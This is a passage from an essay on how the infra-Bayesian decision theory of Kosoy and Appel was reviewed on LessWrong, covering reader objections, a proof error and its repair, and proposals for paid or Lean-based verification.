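| Seven proof posts by Kosoy and Appel (2020 and 2021) | 8 or 9 each | 0 | 0 |
| Four proof posts by Brittany Gelb (2025) | 3 to 13 each | 0 | 0 |

The 11 proof posts have 90 points in total and no comments, while the video series alone has 140 points. LessWrong estimates that the five proof posts from August 2020 take 153 minutes to read. A mathematician could spend that long on a page or two of difficult proof, though the estimate might be right for ordinary prose. Most readers probably never opened the proof posts, so the low scores don't mean that readers doubted the proofs.

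Votes on Matolcsi's two posts show the same preference. His general critique scored almost as highly as the introduction to the theory, but the companion post with his proof and worked examples has only 9 points. Votes are a reasonable guide to what readers found interesting or useful, but they show very little about whether anyone checked the mathematics.

The yearly review added little. None of the three reviews of the introduction and the physicalism post mentions checking a proof, and the authors wrote two of them. Appel endorsed the introduction in one of its two reviews and reported that the Nirvana trick, at first a "weird hack that happens to work", now followed naturally from the mathematics. The other reviewer called the sequence their favourite work of 2020 on the foundations of agents, adding "I say this without actually understanding it". Kosoy wrote the only review of the physicalism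 post.

### What readers questioned

Many comments on the introduction are about its motivation, especially the rule of planning for the worst. One reader worried that an infra-Bayesian agent would destroy resources to stop an imaginary adversary from using them. Appel replied that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and weighs the hypotheses against one another using ordinary probabilities.

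For example, an agent might give a 99% chance to an ordinary world and 1% to a hostile world in which more available energy allows worse outcomes. Burning its energy would lower the value of the ordinary world from 1 to 0.2 and raise the worst case in the hostile world from 0 to 0.5. Burning is then worth 0.203 and not burning is worth 0.99, so the agent leaves the energy alone. It would burn the energy only if it gave the hostile world a probability above about 62%. The reply answers the objection for agents with sensible priors, but it doesn't include a method for choosing such a prior.

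The writer of a newsletter on alignment asked why the agent should assume the worst. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that assumes the best also takes one box if contradicting the prediction brings an infinite penalty instead of an infinite reward. Kosoy agreed, but preferred assuming the worst because it gives guarantees. If the true environment fits one of the agent's learnable hypotheses, the agent eventually gets at least the reward that hypothesis guarantees. An agent that assumes the best has no similar guarantee. The theory's success on Newcomb's problem is therefore not by itself evidence for pessimism.

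Another reader challenged the introduction's claim that Solomonoff induction cannot include anything as hard to compute as itself among its hypotheses. The reader pointed out that a computer can approximate both the predictor and its hypotheses from below, so in one sense they are equally hard to compute. Kosoy replied that anyone able to run the predictor could easily build a sequence it fails on, by always choosing the bit with the lower predicted probability. The reader had found an imprecision, but Kosoy's example preserved the main point. This exchange came closer to checking mathematics than most of the discussion, but it concerned the background to the theory.

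Some commenters tested the definitions. In one example, an agent in an empty room must say "heads" or "tails". In world A, it gets 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and in world B it gets the reverse. The agent has no idea which world it is in, so both answers have a worst case of 0. A voice then announces that a fair coin has landed heads. If the coin had landed tails, world A would have paid 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads", and world B would have paid 0.5 for either.

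The announcement doesn't change what either answer will earn now. But the infra-Bayesian update also counts what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed the other way. Assuming the agent would have said "tails" in that case, this adds 0.5 in world A and 0.25 in world B.

| Answer | World A | World B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tails | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | **0.5** |

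The agent was indifferent before but now prefers tails. A reply compared this to the problem in which Omega asks for money after a coin flip, where, under the theory, the agent should also consider a branch that did not happen. The comparison shows that the behaviour is intended, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the agent should ignore such branches in both problems.

A reader of the physicalism post asked why each hypothesis needs a set of physical states if the calculation discards them before evaluating the agent's choices. Kosoy explained that the states help to determine the prior, but then realised that it might be possible to simplify the theory by reformulating it without them.

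Other readers mainly wanted clearer explanations. One thought the physicalism post would be much clearer after a year of getting used to its symbols, and asked for an explanation of the monotonicity principle in words. Kosoy described an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Under the principle, having both experiences must be at least as good as having only one, and having neither must be the worst outcome. The reader then asked how such a theory could describe people, who can imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy said she did not know, but suggested several possibilities.

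The comments on the basic mathematics post came closest to checking the proofs. A reader could not reconcile a definition with the first proposition, but the problem was confusing notation rather than a false step. Appel explained why the function was linear and conceded that the post used an unusual sign for the negative part of a measure. Appel thought the notation should change, but said that the proof pages were "extremely laggy to edit".

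Forum readers catch mathematical mistakes when the material is familiar. They corrected a passage on sets with no well-defined size in a long explainer from 2023, and the author admitted to having probably mixed up two versions of a textbook proof. Many people with a mathematics degree know that proof, but only a handful know the proofs about infradistributions.

### The error Appel found

The most important known error was in the proof of what Appel calls the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures. An infradistribution can be described as a set of distributions, each with a scale factor λ and a constant *b*, or as a rule that assigns values to payoffs. According to the theorem, every suitable rule comes from taking the lowest value over such a set. Kosoy and Appel switch between the two descriptions throughout the theory, so a failure of the theorem could affect many later results.

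The August 2020 version covered only compact spaces, such as a finite set of outcomes or the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. That December, Kosoy and Appel extended the theory to other spaces, including the whole numbers. The new proof used the wrong notion of when two payoffs are close. Appel later admitted to having been "kinda sloppy" and to not yet having heard of the right notion, the strict topology.

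A simple rule shows what goes wrong. Suppose the outcome is a whole number, and the rule values a payoff by what it pays for very large numbers (more exactly, by the lowest level to which it keeps returning). This rule meets the four basic conditions:

- The average of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their values.
- Raising a payoff never lowers its value.
- A payoff of zero is worth at least zero.
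- Changing a payoff by at most some amount changes its value by no more than that amount.

No set of distributions can produce the rule. The table compares the rule with a distribution in which 0 has probability 1/2, 1 has probability 1/4, 2 has probability 1/8 and so on.

| Payoff | Value under the rule | Expected value under the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the number is above 9, otherwise 0 | 1 | About 0.001 |
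| 1 if the number is above 19, otherwise 0 | 1 | About 0.000001 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every distribution over the whole numbers behaves in roughly this way, because it puts nearly all its weight on finitely many of them. Suppose some set produces the rule. The payoff that is always 0 has value 0, so at least one member of the set must have a *b* below one half. That member assigns the payoff "1 if the number is above *n*" a value of λ times the chance of exceeding *n*, plus *b*. As *n* grows, that chance approaches 0 and the value approaches *b*. For a large enough *n*, the set's lowest value is therefore below 1, which contradicts the rule's value of exactly 1.

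Appel repaired the theorem by requiring that when a family of payoffs shrinks towards a limit, their values shrink towards the value of that limit. The rule above doesn't meet this condition, because its values stay at 1 while the payoffs shrink to 0. With the condition added, the two descriptions match again.

The damage seems to have been limited. The two notions of closeness coincide on a compact space, so this particular mistake does not affect the August 2020 version. The December definition also required that a payoff's value depend almost entirely on what happens in some compact part of the space. The troublesome rule fails that requirement, so the December theorem was probably true even though its proof was wrong. But Appel had to replace the December post's section on topology, including its formula for the distance between two infradistributions.

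Appel announced the repair around April 2022, about 16 months after the faulty proof appeared. The announcement is about 15 pages long, but its proofs take up another 115 pages and Appel offered them only on request, so the correction is even harder for an outsider to check than the original proof. Eight months later, the announcement had one comment. The December post's only comment is by its own authors, who used it to add a further result.

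An earlier correction was to a definition in the basic mathematics post. Kosoy and Appel had used a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, which does not work properly when negative quantities are allowed. They deleted the definition and used a different notion of convergence.

These corrections are good evidence that the authors re-examine their work and admit mistakes. But nobody complained publicly about the faulty proof either, so the lack of complaints about the other proofs is weak evidence that they are correct. Some checking may have happened in private. Alex Mennen and two others gave feedback on drafts of the 2020 posts, mostly to make them easier to follow, and the authors organised a group reading on a chat server. Any errors found there might not have been mentioned on the forum.

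The most useful later check may be *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (Gelb, 2025), which reworks a proposition from one of the original proof posts in more detail. Writing out the missing steps is a good way to find gaps. The post also contains short arguments that a reader can check quickly, including one showing that as two policies become more alike, so do the sets of distributions they lead to. If the policies agree for the first 50 steps, their effects can differ only between histories that match for those 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, such histories are at most 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005, apart. However, the post deals with credal sets, so it cannot fully confirm the repaired theorem.

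### Open discussion without assigned readers

In 2022, a commenter asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and LessWrong, what he thought of infra-Bayesianism. Yudkowsky had often called other people's alignment research unpromising, and the commenter wanted to know whether that included Kosoy's. The commenter said that Kosoy claimed to have a concrete path to a theory of rational agents, but that very few people could evaluate the claim, so the theory had received little discussion. Those who did discuss it seemed fairly impressed.

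Yudkowsky does not appear to have replied, but people who receive many questions leave most of them unanswered, so this is not evidence of a low opinion. The request does show that, two years after the founding posts, an interested reader still could not find an independent expert opinion on the forum and had to ask a well-known person who might never have read the posts. An answer would have influenced many readers, but it would have been weak evidence about the proofs unless Yudkowsky had worked through them.

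Forum review still has advantages. A reader can raise an objection within hours, while Kosoy's article on bandits spent about eight months with a journal. Everyone can see the objection and judge the reply, whereas referees' reports usually stay private. Forum readers also care about AI safety. Matolcsi asked on the forum whether a theorem lets an agent touch a hot stove and whether an agent can regard suffering as bad, and Kosoy answered there. A referee for a learning-theory conference would have had little reason to raise either problem.

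The main disadvantage of forum review is that nobody has to check the proofs. A journal editor can ask a specific person to read a proof and refuse publication until the author fixes any errors. Forum readers choose what to read, and they prefer posts they can understand and discuss. A reader who spends a month on a proof and finds nothing wrong has little to post, and is unlikely to earn many votes for saying so. When readers do report problems, nobody is responsible for making sure that authors fix them.

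Forum review is therefore useful for checking motivation and definitions, which a careful reader can comment on without following every theorem, but it has been almost useless for checking long proofs.

### Paying people to check

The simplest remedy is to pay someone to check the proofs. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk paid £9,600 for three months' work on a summary of the theory. At that rate, two people could spend six months each on the proofs for about £38,000. Experienced mathematicians would probably charge more, but even twice that sum would be well below what CORAL has spent in a year. A funder with less money could pay someone to check only the repaired theorem, once Appel publishes the 115 pages.

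The contract should pay for the checker's time, because a bounty for errors gives nothing to someone who reads carefully and finds the proofs correct. A bonus for each serious error would still be sensible. The funder could also ask the authors to plant a few mistakes in the checker's copy. If the checker finds eight of ten planted mistakes and no others, the proofs probably contain few real errors, but if the checker finds only two, the absence of other finds is very weak evidence that the proofs are correct.

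John Wentworth's $500 bounty was enough to get the theory explained, but checking the proofs takes more work and is less enjoyable, so it would need a larger payment.

Exercises are a way to check the proofs that takes fewer resources. Appel has written problems that guide readers to prove parts of the theory, and posted the first set in September 2022. A reader who proves a theorem without seeing the published proof provides good evidence that the theorem is correct. But Appel had already found that feedback was sparse, because someone had to work through all the problems before their feedback was much use.

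A journal devoted to alignment could help with work such as infra-Bayesian physicalism, which suits neither a forum nor a learning-theory conference. It could ask one referee to check the proofs and another to judge whether the definitions make sense for AI. It would still have to find qualified referees and probably pay them, since a few weeks of unpaid work is not enough to review hundreds of pages.

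### What a computer could check

Formal verification avoids the shortage of readers by having a computer check proofs. Someone writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the previous ones. Length is no longer a decisive obstacle. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician at Anthropic had found it with the company's AI, so people no longer have to write every line.

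Nobody seems to have formalised an infra-Bayesian theorem yet, but many of the ingredients exist in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes one of them, the Markov kernel, which assigns a probability distribution to each possible input, such as a distribution over the next observation for each action. Kosoy and Appel's "infrakernels" assign an infradistribution instead. Mathlib also has a theorem that builds a distribution over endless sequences from the probabilities at each step, which is useful for describing an agent that never stops interacting with its environment.

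Some of the other tools are less complete. In October 2025, Mathlib had a definition of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, but only a few of its properties. Kosoy and Appel use a version of this divergence for credal sets. Other researchers have already used Lean to verify results about the expected costs of Markov decision processes, which model sequential decisions. One team wrote more than 42,000 lines to formalise three different proofs of a classical theorem about random sequences. By that standard, formalising the whole infra-Bayesian theory would be a large project.

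The repaired theorem would be a good one to check first in Lean, because so much depends on it and the error in its original proof is of a kind Lean can catch. That proof relied on a standard result about separating sets, which holds only if the sets are open, closed or compact in the right sense. A person can assume this condition without noticing, but Lean requires the author to prove it and to state which notion of closeness applies. Appel would probably have found the mistake as soon as he or she tried to complete that step.

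With a formal proof, people could also skip the 115 pages of argument and read only the definitions and the statement of the theorem, which might take up a few pages. They would still need to read these carefully, because someone might, for example, make the proof easier by assuming that every space is compact. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would not cover the cases that caused the trouble.

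Even a faithful formalisation cannot show whether a definition captures what it is meant to capture. One example is the "bridge transform" in Physicalism, a construction for working out which computations the universe runs. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.2 if it is 1. The agent knows these probabilities but not the output.

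| Lamp | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Off | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | **0.3** |

The overlap is the part of the lamp's behaviour that could be the same whatever the output is. Kosoy and Appel's theorem states that the highest probability the agent can give to the program not running is exactly this overlap, 0.3. If the lamp behaved identically in both cases, the overlap would be 1, and its behaviour would be no evidence that the program was running. Lean could confirm the theorem, but it could not establish that this is the right meaning of "running a program". Kosoy and Appel justify the construction mainly by its pleasing mathematical properties.

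They were also unsure how to define what an agent's choice controls. Under one definition, the agent chooses for every copy of its program, including copies with false memories. Under the other, it is responsible only for situations it could really have reached through its own earlier actions, with its computer working correctly. They preferred the second definition but called it tentative because they had only one result to support it. A computer can check theorems about either definition, but people have to decide which one describes an agent they want to build.

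A theorem's importance is also a matter of judgement. Lean would accept a valid proof of a regret bound whether the bound became informative after a thousand rounds or only after 640 million.
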